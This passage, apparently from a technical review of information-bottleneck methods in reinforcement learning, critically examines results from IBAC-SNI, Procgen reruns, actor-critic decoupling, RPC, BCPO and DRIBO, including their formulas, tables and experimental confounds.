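They first tested the claim about small datasets on an artificial five-class classification task. Each input was a list of 100 numbers that encoded its class twice, once as a noisy pattern across the whole list and once as a 20-number pattern pasted over part of it. Only the short patterns were the same in training and test, so the test loss showed how much a network relied on them. Every network fitted the training data perfectly. Most regularisers (methods for reducing overfitting) gave similar test results, but the information penalty did better when training data were scarce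 or when the short patterns were only slightly more general than the long ones.

This test did involve a shift, because the long patterns changed. The bottleneck objective alone does not explain the result, since a code for the class needs log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits whichever pattern the network uses. The advantage probably comes from how the penalty affects learning from a limited sample.

### From the policy gradient to a penalty

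Alemi and Fischer designed their penalty for labelled data, but an agent has no labels for the correct action. Igl and colleagues instead use the advantage A(s,a), which is how much better action a is than the policy's average choice in state s. The standard policy gradient is

∇J = E[A(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s)]

This has the same form as the gradient for a classifier that predicts the agent's own actions, with each example weighted by its advantage. Training makes better-than-average actions more likely and the others less likely.

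To apply the bottleneck, Igl and colleagues define a distribution p(s,a) proportional to ρ(s) π(a|s) A(s,a), where ρ(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s. They treat this distribution as fixed training data, then maximise the information that Z provides about the action while penalising I(S;Z). The step is a heuristic. Some advantages are negative, and exact advantages average to zero under the policy, so p(s,a) cannot be a true probability distribution. The resulting loss is still usable, because it is the ordinary policy-gradient loss with a noisy latent state and an added penalty:

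L = −E[A(s,a) log q(a|z)] + λ_V L_V − λ_H H[q(a|z)] + β E KL[p(z|s) ‖ r(z)]

The first term trains the actor, which now chooses actions from the sampled latent z. L_V is the critic's squared prediction error. H is an entropy bonus, which stops the policy from settling on one action too soon. The last term is the variational upper bound on I(S;Z).

The best β was 10⁻⁶ on Multiroom and 10⁻⁴ on CoinRun. At 10⁻⁴, an extra nat of information (about 1.4 bits) adds only 0.0001 to the loss. The results show that a light penalty can help, but Igl and colleagues do not report how many bits the latent state carried, so it is unclear how narrow the bottleneck was.

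### Selective Noise Injection

The noise that an information penalty needs can interfere with reinforcement learning in three ways. It can make the agent take a bad action, such as stepping into lava, which ends the episode before the agent can reach any later rewards. It can also destabilise PPO's updates. PPO reuses each batch of data for several updates and corrects for the mismatch with the ratio of the current policy to the one that collected the data. If the two policies receive different noise, this ratio varies more. Finally, a noisy critic adds variance to the updates of the actor and the critic.

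Selective Noise Injection (SNI) switches the noise off wherever it does not help to regularise the agent. The agent collects data with z = μ(s), the mean of the encoder's output, and the critic also uses this mean. The policy update then mixes two gradients computed from the same data:

λ × (gradient for the noise-free policy) + (1 − λ) × (gradient for the noisy policy)

With λ = 1, noise never affects the policy, and Igl and colleagues note that the information penalty effectively becomes a penalty on the squared size of the activations. Without noise, such a penalty does not cap the number of bits. Comparing λ = 1 with λ = 0.5 therefore tests whether the noise contributes anything. Even with λ = 0.5, the agent acts on the noise-free mean, so the penalty limits what the noisy policy can use during training but does not strictly limit the information available to the agent when it plays.

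### Multiroom

In Multiroom, the agent has to reach a goal square by crossing one to three rooms and opening the doors between them. It sees the whole 11 by 11 grid. Each episode uses a new random layout drawn from the full distribution, so there is no separate test set. The agent still has to generalise in order to learn, because it rarely sees the same state twice.

IBAC with SNI reached the goal in 43% of two-room and 21% of three-room layouts, averaged over 30 runs. Agents without the information penalty solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. SNI slightly reduced performance in layouts with one room but improved it in those with more rooms.

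The penalty clearly helped the agent learn, but the experiment did not measure performance under distribution shift. The penalty may also have helped the agent explore, since the agent receives no reward until it gets through the last door.

### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game designed to measure overfitting. The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The same generator produces the training and test levels. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some even with 16,000.

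Igl and colleagues trained their agents on the same 500 levels as Cobbe and colleagues, but tested them only on new levels of the highest difficulty. The mix of difficulties may therefore have differed between training and test, but the rules and the style of the images did not. All their main agents, including the baseline, used weight decay and data augmentation. Weight decay penalises large network weights, and the data augmentation covered random rectangles of the image with random colours. Some agents also used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics of the current batch, or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

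| Comparison | What it isolates | Result on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout with and without SNI | Noise treatment | SNI helped, but both did worse than the baseline |
| IBAC with and without SNI | Noise treatment | SNI helped significantly |
| IBAC-SNI against the baseline | Penalty and noise treatment together | IBAC-SNI did significantly better |
| IBAC-SNI with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 | Noise in part of the policy update | λ = 0.5 did better |

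SNI alone does not explain the gain, because dropout with SNI did not beat the baseline. The result for λ = 1 suggests that limiting information helped more than keeping activations small, but the penalty needed SNI to work well. Igl and colleagues plot the scores as curves from three runs and do not state final values, so it is hard to quantify how much SNI and the penalty each contributed.

IBAC also depended on the other regularisers, because its penalty did not prevent overfitting by itself. Without weight decay and augmentation, it learned faster, but its test performance declined with longer training. Igl and colleagues conjecture that it finds general features early and overfits later, which fits their argument about scarce early data.

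Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random in this game improved generalisation more than weight decay, dropout, augmentation or batch normalisation did, although training took longer. SNI keeps this kind of randomness, because the actor still samples its actions from a distribution.

### The wider Procgen suite

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran IBAC-SNI on all 16 Procgen games, which include a version of CoinRun. They followed the standard protocol of 200 training levels per game, with ten runs per method. They used the released code with the settings that had worked best on CoinRun: β = 10⁻⁴, λ = 0.5, weight decay and augmentation. The table shows scores as a percentage of PPO's on the same game, combined across all 16.

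| Method | Training mean | Test mean | Test median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| IBAC-SNI | 103.4 | 102.9 | 86.2 |
| Mixreg (trains on blends of observations) | 104.2 | 114.6 | 105.9 |
| PLR (replays the levels with most left to learn) | 106.7 | 128.3 | 107.1 |
| UCB-DrAC (chooses an augmentation for each game) | 118.9 | 139.7 | 118.5 |

Raileanu and colleagues proposed UCB-DrAC, which transforms the image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and penalises the agent if its policy or value estimate changes as a result. This trains the agent to ignore those particular differences, whereas an information penalty applies equally to all information.

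IBAC-SNI beat PPO on the test levels of only six games, even though it also had weight decay and augmentation. Its mean also depends heavily on Heist, in which the agent collects keys to reach a gem. IBAC-SNI scored 9.8 there against PPO's 2.4, or about four times as much. Without Heist, its mean over the other 15 games would be about 83. (This calculation takes PPO's test score on Dodgeball as 1.7. The published table has 11.7, but only 1.7 is consistent with the published averages.)

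Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measures the scores of an agent that acts at random as a reference point. The next table compares these with some of the scores from the rerun.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | IBAC-SNI, training | IBAC-SNI, test | Random play, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 3.2 |
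| Miner | 12.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| StarPilot | 29.8 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 4.0 | 19.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

PPO did no better than chance on new Heist levels, so dividing by its score exaggerates any improvement. Each attempt at a Heist level earns a reward of either 0 or 10, so IBAC-SNI apparently solved 98% of the new levels but only 48% of the training levels. That is hard to explain when both sets come from the same generator, and it could reflect an error in the table or the evaluation. On BigFish, IBAC-SNI had the best training score of the methods in the per-game results, but its test score was equal to that of random play.

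On CoinRun itself, the advantage over PPO was 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The gain did not carry over to most games with the same settings. The rerun does not refute the 2019 result, because it used different levels and a different training budget, and β was not tuned for each game.

Keshari audited released code and found that IBAC-SNI's original code reports a running average of scores collected during training, which mixes several versions of the policy. The training and test scores are measured the same way, so comparing them is fair, but neither exactly reflects the final agent's performance.

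### Information for the actor and the critic

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest why a shared latent state might overfit. They compare two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game, whose opening screens have the same layout but different backgrounds. The best first action is the same, but PPO needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so the discounted values differ. The agent cannot see how long a level is, so to predict the value accurately it has to recognise the level, for example from the background, which is useless information on a new level.

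This is a practical version of the gap between π\*-sufficiency and Q\*-sufficiency. It also affects IBAC, whose critic reads the compressed latent state. The critic's loss encourages the encoder to keep information that identifies the level, despite the penalty on bits, even if the actor does not need it.

Raileanu and Fergus gave the policy and the value function separate networks, and trained the policy network to predict advantages as well, since these depend less on the length of a level. The resulting agent, DAAC, had a mean test score of 162.3% of PPO's on Procgen. Removing either change made it worse. A second version, IDAAC, also trained the encoder to remove information about which of two observations came first in an episode, and scored 163.7%. The gain from explicitly removing this information is small compared with the variation of about 6 points between runs, so most of the improvement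 over PPO came from separating the networks and predicting advantages.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the information that separate actor and critic networks retain. For PPO on Procgen, the table shows how the estimated information in each network's latent state differs from that in the latent state of a shared network.

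| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| The next latent state | −96% | +324% |

So the actor's latent state became less specific to the level and almost useless for predicting the next latent state, while the critic's changed in the opposite direction. The separate networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters, so extra capacity does not explain why separating them helped.

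The actor's latent state also held more information about value, even though it was not trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic influences the actor's updates and therefore which states the agent visits, and the observations became more informative about value. The fraction of that information that the actor's encoder kept did not change significantly.

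Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound on the generalisation gap. If L is the identity of the training level, |L| the number of training levels and Z_A the actor's latent state, then

gap ≤ √[ 2D² I(Z_A;L) / |L| ]

where D is twice the largest possible absolute value of a state. With 200 levels and returns between 0 and 10, 3 nats of information about the level allow a gap of about 3.5. Cutting that information by 20% lowers the bound by about 11%. The bound has a similar form to the one for cloned policies from Zisselman and colleagues, and likewise does not cover shifted levels.

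The relevant quantity here is how much information the latent state carries about which level the agent is in. An information penalty reduces this only indirectly, by penalising all information in the latent state, and the quantity cannot always reach zero. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The best latent state for its actor has only two values, one for each action. If some levels contain more defective parts than others, even this latent state reveals something about the level.

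Their experiments with additional training objectives broadly support the theory. An objective that organised the latent space by differences in value usually increased information about the level and lowered performance. Data augmentation improved training and test scores for all three algorithms they tried, although it changed the measured information little. They estimated this information from distances between nearby points. The estimates indicate how easily a level can be identified from the latent state, but do not establish how many bits a penalty should remove.

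### Distillation as a filter

Training across several levels can also remove level-specific features without a penalty on information. *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (Guillet, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) studied distillation, which trains one student network to imitate several experts.

They started with a task in which the agent has to balance a pendulum upright. Three numbers describe its state, but the researchers expanded the input to 30 by adding:

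- ten combinations of the true variables that changed from level to level
- ten noisy combinations that were the same in every level
- three copies of other inputs, which also changed between levels
- four inputs of pure noise

They trained one expert on each of 12 levels, distilled the experts into a student, and repeated this 150 times. The experts relied on both the three true variables and the changing combinations, while the student relied only on the true variables. Four experts were enough for most of this filtering, but good scores on new levels required more. The student's latent states also separated the best actions more clearly. A linear classifier identified the best action with 91.3% accuracy from the experts' latent states, 91.6% from those of a student with two experts, and 95.8% with 24.

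Guillet and colleagues call this a bottleneck, but nothing limits the width of the student's latent state or the number of bits it carries. The filtering probably occurs because a rule based on the changing combinations cannot fit every level. Comparing environments to find an invariant cue relies on the same principle. Each expert trained on only one level while the student trained on all of them, so the comparison does not separate the effect of distillation from that of more varied training.

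The results on Procgen were weaker. The researchers distilled experts from 50 levels of each of three games, then counted the pixels that strongly affected the network's output. Compared with the experts, the student relied on 37% fewer pixels in BigFish, 19% fewer in Jumper and 4% fewer in CoinRun. Yet the student transferred well only in CoinRun, where it solved more than half of 100 new levels. In the other two games, almost no agent succeeded on new levels. So across these games, ignoring more of the image did not go with better transfer. CoinRun may simply be easier, since running right and jumping as soon as possible is often enough to reach the coin. When the student failed in CoinRun, it had usually run into an enemy, so its policy was too simple for those levels.

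## Robots and mazes whose dynamics change

Every Procgen test kept the game's dynamics the same. When the dynamics change, for example because a robot has to carry a load, a single observation may not show the change, so a bottleneck has nothing to filter out. It can then help only by making the agent's behaviour less sensitive to the change.

Whether that is possible depends on whether the change in dynamics alters the best action. Suppose a fault on the lava grid makes one forward move in ten fail. The best move in most cells stays the same, so an agent that ignores the fault loses little. If the fault instead swaps the left and right turns, the old policy turns the wrong way at every corner. An agent that meets swapped controls in half its episodes needs one extra bit to tell which kind of episode it is in, and compression that removes this bit makes good control impossible.

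### Raising the penalty during training

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximise reward while keeping I(S;Z) below a limit. In practice they maximise

E[R] − β E KL[p(z|s) ‖ N(0, I)]

where R is the return and the second term is the same variational upper bound that Igl and colleagues used. The penalty also enters the reward at each step, which gives the agent a reason to avoid states that take many bits to encode. (The paper prints this reward term with a plus sign, but the objective requires a minus.)

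A heavy penalty at the start of training competes with the reward and can prevent the agent from learning a good policy. Lu and colleagues therefore start with a noise-free encoder and no penalty, then gradually raise the penalty's weight, β. By the time the penalty is heavy, the encoder already extracts useful information and only has to discard more of the rest. One training run produces a series of policies, each with a tighter bottleneck than the one before.

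Their maze experiment changed the layout but kept the rules the same. In each trial, an agent trained on three random mazes and then continued training on a fourth. With β = 0.05, it reached a mean reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as an agent without a bottleneck, while β = 0.0001 made almost no difference. The best action in a given cell depends on the layout, but the observation includes the walls and the goal, so the encoder can pass on what the agent needs. Because the agent kept learning on the new maze, the experiment measured how fast it adapted, not its zero-shot performance.

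The robot experiments were zero-shot. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns 1 point per step up to 200. Lu and colleagues varied the strength of the push and the length of the pole. The agents with and without a bottleneck both did well in training, but the one without failed on unseen pole lengths, while the other coped with almost every test setting. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run forwards, they varied the density of its torso. Both agents got worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped in most settings, especially at low densities. In Humanoid, they scaled the robot's mass and the damping of its joints, and the bottleneck raised the average reward on unseen settings by about 30%.

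### More than 10 standard deviations

According to the paper's abstract, agents can generalise to parameters "more than 10 standard deviations away" from the training distribution, but the abstract doesn't specify a task or a parameter. The table shows how far each test went. It assumes that training values were spread evenly over their range, so the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12.

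| Task and parameter | Training range | Farthest test value | Standard deviations from training mean | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, push force | 7 to 13 | 160 | 87 | Near-optimal |
| CartPole, pole length | 0.45 to 0.55 | 6.8 | 218 | Near-optimal |
| HalfCheetah, torso density | 750 to 1,000 | 2,000 | 16 | Reward falls |
| Humanoid, mass and damping scale | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.5 or 1.55 | 4 | Not given separately |

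The claim therefore fits CartPole best. The agent scored above 195 there in all six combinations of extreme force (80 or 160) and extreme length (1.7, 3.4 or 6.8). The paper also concludes that the CartPole policy handles parameters more than 10 times larger than in training, which matches these values.

The numbers are large partly because the training ranges were narrow. The task is also unusually forgiving. A longer pole tips more slowly and gives the agent more time to react. When the pole is nearly upright, one push affects its rotation roughly in proportion to the force divided by the length. That ratio ran from about 13 to 29 in training. In the six extreme combinations it was about 12, 24, 24, 47, 47 and 94, so half of them were inside the training range or just below it.

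The agent also has only two actions and never decides how hard to push. Pushing towards the side where the pole is falling remains a good rule for many forces and lengths, so the best action probably changed little. The HalfCheetah agent sets the torque at every joint, and the right torque depends on the weight it has to move. HalfCheetah is also the task in which both agents earned less reward outside the training range.

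The gain depended on the penalty weight β. In CartPole, the agent solved more of the 20 unseen settings as β rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then far fewer as β rose further. The appendix gives the best value as 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is above that range, so it is unclear exactly where the peak lies. HalfCheetah showed the same pattern, with its best policy at 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the best value for Humanoid was 8 × 10⁻³. Because rewards differ in scale between tasks and the paper does not report how many bits each agent kept, we cannot tell from these weights which agent had the narrowest bottleneck.

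Lu and colleagues apparently chose the best policy in each series by its scores on the evaluation settings, which include the test parameters. This favours the bottleneck, because the baseline had no equivalent setting to tune. The baseline's encoder also had no noise. Training with noise in the latent state makes a policy tolerate small errors in its estimates of positions and speeds, and that tolerance may explain why the bottleneck helped when the pole moved in an unfamiliar way.

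### Charging only for what the agent failed to predict

The penalties of Igl and of Lu charge the full price for every observation, even one that the agent could have predicted. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, remove that charge. Their method, RPC, limits the information in a whole sequence of states:

I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C

As with a single observation, comparing the encoder's output with a prior m gives an upper bound:

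E[log p(z₁, z₂, … | s₁, s₂, …) − log m(z₁, z₂, …)]

The encoder φ handles each state separately, so the first term splits into a sum of log φ(zₜ|sₜ). For the prior, Eysenbach and colleagues use a learned model, m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ), which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The bound then splits into a cost for each step:

costₜ₊₁ = log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ)

On average, this is the KL divergence between the encoder's output for the new state and the model's prediction beforehand. If the prediction was perfect, the divergence is zero. The first observation has no predecessor, so its prior is a standard normal.

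Subtracting the cost from the ordinary reward, at a price of λ per bit, gives the modified reward:

r̃ = r(sₜ,aₜ) + λ [log m(zₜ₊₁|zₜ,aₜ) − log φ(zₜ₊₁|sₜ₊₁)]

Training adjusts λ automatically, raising it when the agent exceeds its bit budget and lowering it when the agent stays below.

Suppose the latent state is the agent's cell on an 8 by 8 grid. With a fixed prior that treats all cells as equally likely, each observation takes 6 bits, so ten take 60. With an accurate model, the first takes 6 bits and the other nine take none, because the agent can work out its new cell from the old one and its move. If some cells are icy and a move from them fails half the time, finding out whether such a move worked takes 1 bit. The agent will therefore take a detour around the ice if it gives up less than λ in reward for each icy step it avoids.

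The agent can thus save bits by learning a latent state that is easy to predict and by staying in states where prediction is easy. The critic estimates the future sum of the modified reward, so the policy is also trained to reduce the bits used at later steps. The critic takes the full state as input instead of the latent state, which removes the conflict in IBAC, where value prediction encourages the shared encoder to keep level-specific information.

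### What prediction saves

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with three other bottlenecks at the same number of bits per observation. At 0.3 bits on Walker, a two-legged running task, the returns were:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 |
| Information penalty with a recurrent network | 1,978 |
| Penalty on each observation, as in Igl and colleagues | About 530 |
| The same penalty, also subtracted from the reward, as in Lu and colleagues | About 530 |

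A recurrent network carries a memory from step to step, so it could in principle learn the same strategy as RPC, but it did not here. The version that also subtracts the penalty from the reward failed, which suggests that the learned prediction accounted for most of RPC's advantage. RPC did better than the alternatives on almost all of the six tasks, particularly at low bit rates.

The latent vector had 50 dimensions throughout. On HalfCheetah, a policy without compression used all 50, one with a budget of 10 bits used 10, and one with 0.3 bits used 2. Penalising bits can therefore reduce the number of dimensions a policy uses without shrinking the vector itself.

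Compression changed what the agents did as well as what they encoded. In a driving simulator, agents with fewer bits overtook less often. In a version without overtaking, the bits per observation increased when another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed agent kept more than 30 metres away. With compression, a walking robot took longer strides, because each contact with the ground took many bits to track.

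*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) applies a similar idea to actions. Its agents earn extra reward for action sequences that a compression algorithm or a learned model can shorten. They earned more task reward than strong standard agents on a series of control tasks, so simple behaviour need not lower it. With RPC, reward on the training task often does fall, and Eysenbach and colleagues name this as the main limitation of policies that use few bits.

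### Missing observations, heavier bodies and slippery floors

An agent that can predict its next latent state can also act when observations are missing. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped each observation at random with some probability, and RPC used its model's predictions in place of the missing ones. All methods did about equally well with every observation present, but RPC received more reward than the others when many were missing. The comparison included standard policies with a separately trained model, so RPC's advantage came from training the policy and the model to suit each other, not just from having a model.

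The paper also proves that a policy acting only on predictions loses at most R_max √(C/2) compared with one that sees every state, where R_max is the highest possible return. With γ = 0.99, this guarantee is informative only if information use averages less than 0.02 nats per step. The missing-observation experiments support the method, but their lowest budget was 0.1 bits (about 0.07 nats), which is too high for the guarantee to be informative.

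The researchers tested changed dynamics on Ant, a four-legged robot. They multiplied the mass of every body part by a constant, or reduced the friction, without retraining the policy. Compressed policies coped better with heavy bodies and slippery floors than an uncompressed policy. Comparing 0.3 with 3 bits per observation showed a trade-off between performance and robustness. In a separate test, an adversary made small changes to the robot's state, chosen to do as much harm as possible. Agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

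Standard agents already coped with the changes in mass and friction used in earlier work, so Eysenbach and colleagues had to test much larger ones. Over the smaller range, then, good behaviour hardly depended on either parameter. A much heavier robot needs different torques, but the policy has no input for its mass, so compression cannot have helped by removing information about mass. More likely, the compressed agent learned a steadier gait, which leaves more room for error. The mass and friction tests compared RPC only with an uncompressed policy, so they do not show whether a simpler bottleneck, or a direct penalty on risky movement, would have worked as well.

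RPC's representation also sped up learning on new tasks. After training a robot arm to push an object to a target, the researchers reused the latent codes as commands, each triggering a sequence of actions. Searching for one or two good codes solved three new tasks faster than learning from scratch. On the hardest task, which involved a wall, learning from scratch eventually did better. As in Lu's mazes, this was fast adaptation to a new task rather than zero-shot transfer.

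A preference for predictable states has a drawback when the dynamics change, because an agent can discover that its body has become heavier only if it observes something it did not predict. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with exploration, since the most informative states may be the hardest to compress.

### Compressing a guess about the context

In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues have the agent infer the changed parameter, which they treat as a hidden context C that stays fixed during an episode. An encoder maps the states, actions and rewards in a ten-step window O to a latent code Z, and the policy acts on Z and the full current state. The bottleneck in their method, Bottlenecked Contextual Policy Optimization (BCPO), therefore restricts the information the policy gets from the agent's history but not from the current state.

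Gu and colleagues distinguish two properties of the code Z. It is observation-sufficient if it keeps all the information in the window O about the context C, so that I(C;Z) = I(C;O). It is control-sufficient if a policy that sees Z can achieve the same return as the best policy that sees C. A stronger form of control sufficiency also requires the optimal value of every action to be the same given Z as given C, much like the Q\*-sufficiency of Rakelly and colleagues. Gu and colleagues prove that if the window identifies the context without error, an observation-sufficient code and a policy with optimal return together meet this stronger requirement. Training can therefore be split into identifying the context and then learning to act on it.

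This means that BCPO never directly estimates which information control needs. Its encoder minimises

β KL[q(z|o) ‖ N(0, I)] − Î(C;Z)

where Î is a contrastive estimate of mutual information. It rewards the encoder for giving similar codes to windows from the same context and different codes to windows from different contexts. Training therefore needs to know which windows share a context, even though the policy never sees the parameter. The policy's gradients stop at Z, so the reward does not shape the code. If two masses call for exactly the same gait, the encoder still learns to tell them apart unless β makes the distinction too expensive.

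The theory obscures this problem. Gu and colleagues also claim that every code with the stronger form of control sufficiency is observation-sufficient. Their proof assumes that any two different contexts give some action a different optimal value, which is not always true. If a move leads to one cell in one context and to an equally valuable cell in another, the dynamics differ but all the optimal values can be the same. A code could then merge the two contexts without losing reward.

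Training begins with random actions, which supply data to pre-train the encoder. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A sampler picks a context, favouring those in which the agent already does well, and the agent plays an episode.
2. The encoder trains on the newest part of the stored data. Older data came from earlier policies and would bias the information estimate.
3. The encoder recomputes the codes for a batch of stored experience, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, updates the policy and critics. The encoder gets many more updates per round than the policy.
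4. The penalty weight β rises, from 0.0001 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end.

The schedule resembles that of Lu and colleagues and has a similar purpose. A rich code helps early learning, and a compact one is meant to make the final policy robust.

### BCPO outside its training range

Gu and colleagues tested BCPO on CartPole and five simulated robots. They multiplied the masses of parts of each robot by a factor κ. In CartPole, κ multiplied the masses of the cart and pole and the pole's length. The overall training range for κ was 0.75 to 2.0, but for the robots BCPO trained on only four values between 0.75 and 1.75. Test values were spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5, so for the robots half of them lay between the lowest and highest training values. The average return therefore mixes interpolation and extrapolation.

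The table compares BCPO with four of the seven alternatives. Domain randomisation draws a new κ for each episode from the whole training range, and round-robin training cycles through a fixed set of values. Neither gives the policy any information about κ. The raw-history agent receives the full ten-step window without an encoder, and the parameter estimator receives a single best guess of the context.

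| Method | CartPole | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCPO | 365 | 1,234 | 1,652 | **3,129** | **1,965** | **2,106** |
| Domain randomisation | 384 | 1,266 | 1,716 | 2,450 | 1,685 | 2,018 |
| Round-robin | 337 | 1,154 | 1,545 | 2,832 | 1,716 | 2,080 |
| Raw history | **419** | **1,477** | **1,742** | 2,178 | 102 | 698 |
| Parameter estimator | 10 | 31 | 32 | −150 | −4 | 101 |

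According to the paper's text, BCPO leads on five of the six tasks, but in its results table BCPO ranks first on only three: HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. In the Walker2d column above, the raw-history agent scores highest, at 1,742, but a curriculum method not shown there reached 1,763.

Comparing BCPO with round-robin training is the closest test of whether knowing the mass matters, because on the robots both used the same four mass values. On the wider test range, BCPO scored higher on all six tasks, by 1% to 14%. For most tasks that is similar to the variation between runs, so a policy that ignored the mass did nearly as well. In CartPole, Hopper and HalfCheetah, BCPO's lead fell from 22%, 21% and 26% on the training contexts to 8%, 7% and 10% on the wider range, so in these tasks the code was most useful in contexts the encoder had been trained on.

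On HalfCheetah, the parameter estimator scored 1,505 in training contexts but −150 at test. Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to biased estimates in unfamiliar contexts, which lead the agent into unfamiliar states and cause further errors. BCPO, which uses a noisy code, avoided this failure.

Gu and colleagues describe the raw-history agent as BCPO without the bottleneck, but it also lacks the contrastive loss. Its input is also much wider, with 1,140 numbers for ten steps of Ant's states, actions and rewards, compared with 15 in BCPO's code. The raw-history agent scored only 8 on Ant's training contexts, so it failed to learn the task, and its test score is no evidence about generalisation. In a separate experiment, rising schedules for β beat fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. None of these runs kept β at zero throughout, so BCPO's gain could come from the contrastive loss or the narrow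 code as much as from the penalty on bits.

A stress test widened the range of κ to between 0.1 and 5. BCPO's returns fell smoothly on both sides of the training range, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a sign that the encoder still recognises unfamiliar contexts. However, a policy that made little use of the encoder's code could produce the same decline.

### When the best action reverses

Changes in mass, force and length are gradual, and a slightly wrong action is often good enough, so an agent may not need a bottleneck to handle them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* presents a method that trains in a single context and approximates action values in nearby contexts from how dynamics and rewards vary with the context parameter. The approximation is first-order, so it relies on dynamics and rewards varying smoothly.

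Reversing a motor is a harder case, because the action that used to push the cart left now pushes it right. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) covers contexts that combine such a reversal with continuous variation. It defines a "structural information bottleneck", which favours information about whether the motor runs forwards or backwards and penalises information about the continuous variation within each mode. This protects the one bit that control needs, whereas an ordinary penalty applies equally to every bit. The method has no explicit information penalty. Its encoder learns only by predicting the dynamics, and the paper claims that constraints built into the network make the result approximate the structural bottleneck.

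An unplanned bottleneck can remove the same kind of information. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* analyses DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and keeps a compact memory of the past. Under assumptions that include noisy observations and smoothly varying dynamics, it concludes that this memory always leaves a fixed fraction of the uncertainty about the context unresolved. It proposes adding a separate context encoder to give the agent more information.

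Experiments with a frozen world model also suggest that identifying the change helps. In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), the model was trained on individual rules of a grid world, then tested on predicting the results of actions under unseen pairs of rules. Its accuracy on the same test questions rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with a context length of 256. For a point mass under unfamiliar force settings, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 32.9%. However, more context did not improve every kind of prediction. Under an unseen rule in which a gate blocks horizontal movement, overall accuracy improved, but the model got worse at cases where the gate should have stopped the agent, often predicting that the agent would pass through.

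## Images whose backgrounds and colours change

When only the appearance of a task changes, the best action in each underlying state stays the same. A latent state that leaves out the background can therefore be sufficient for choosing the best action both in training and at test, but it is difficult to get the encoder to leave the background out.

An information penalty cannot teach an encoder to ignore the background if the background never varies in training. Suppose every training level on the lava grid has a black floor. The floor's colour then carries zero bits, so the penalty is the same whether or not the encoder would respond to a grey floor. If half the training levels had white floors, the colour would carry 1 bit, and the encoder could reduce the penalty by ignoring it. This variation can come from the training environment or from data augmentation. The methods DRIBO, REPDIB,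 ROUSER and VIGOR each depend on at least one of these sources, so a good result does not by itself show that a bottleneck was responsible.

### Two views of one sequence

In *DRIBO*, Fan and Li (2021) apply two random augmentations to the same sequence of frames to produce two views of it. They assume that each view contains everything the agent needs to choose the best action, so anything that appears in only one view must be irrelevant.

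Let O₁ and O₂ be the two views of a frame, Z₁ and Z₂ the latent states that the encoder computes from them, and "past" the previous latent state and action. The information that Z₁ carries about its own view has two parts:

I(Z₁;O₁ | past) = I(Z₁;O₁ | O₂, past) + I(Z₁;O₂ | past)

If Z₁ carries 10 bits about its view and 7 of them are also present in the other view, the first part is 3 bits and the second is 7. DRIBO tries to shrink the first part, which is specific to one view, and enlarge the second, which both views share. (The main text prints this loss with its signs reversed, but the derivation in the appendix has them right.)

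Neither part is practical to compute, so Fan and Li put an upper bound in place of the specific information and a lower bound in place of the shared information. The loss becomes

−I(Z₁;Z₂ | past) + β D[p(z₁|o₁, past) ‖ p(z₂|o₂, past)]

where D is the symmetrised KL divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. One training step goes as follows:

1. The algorithm samples a batch of stored 32-frame sequences and augments each one twice.
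2. A recurrent encoder turns each frame, together with the previous latent state and action, into a distribution over latent states and draws a sample from it.
3. A contrastive loss rewards the encoder if the two samples from the same frame match each other better than they match the other samples in the batch. This raises the estimate of the shared information.
4. The divergence term pulls the two distributions for each frame together. Its weight β rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 during training on robot tasks.
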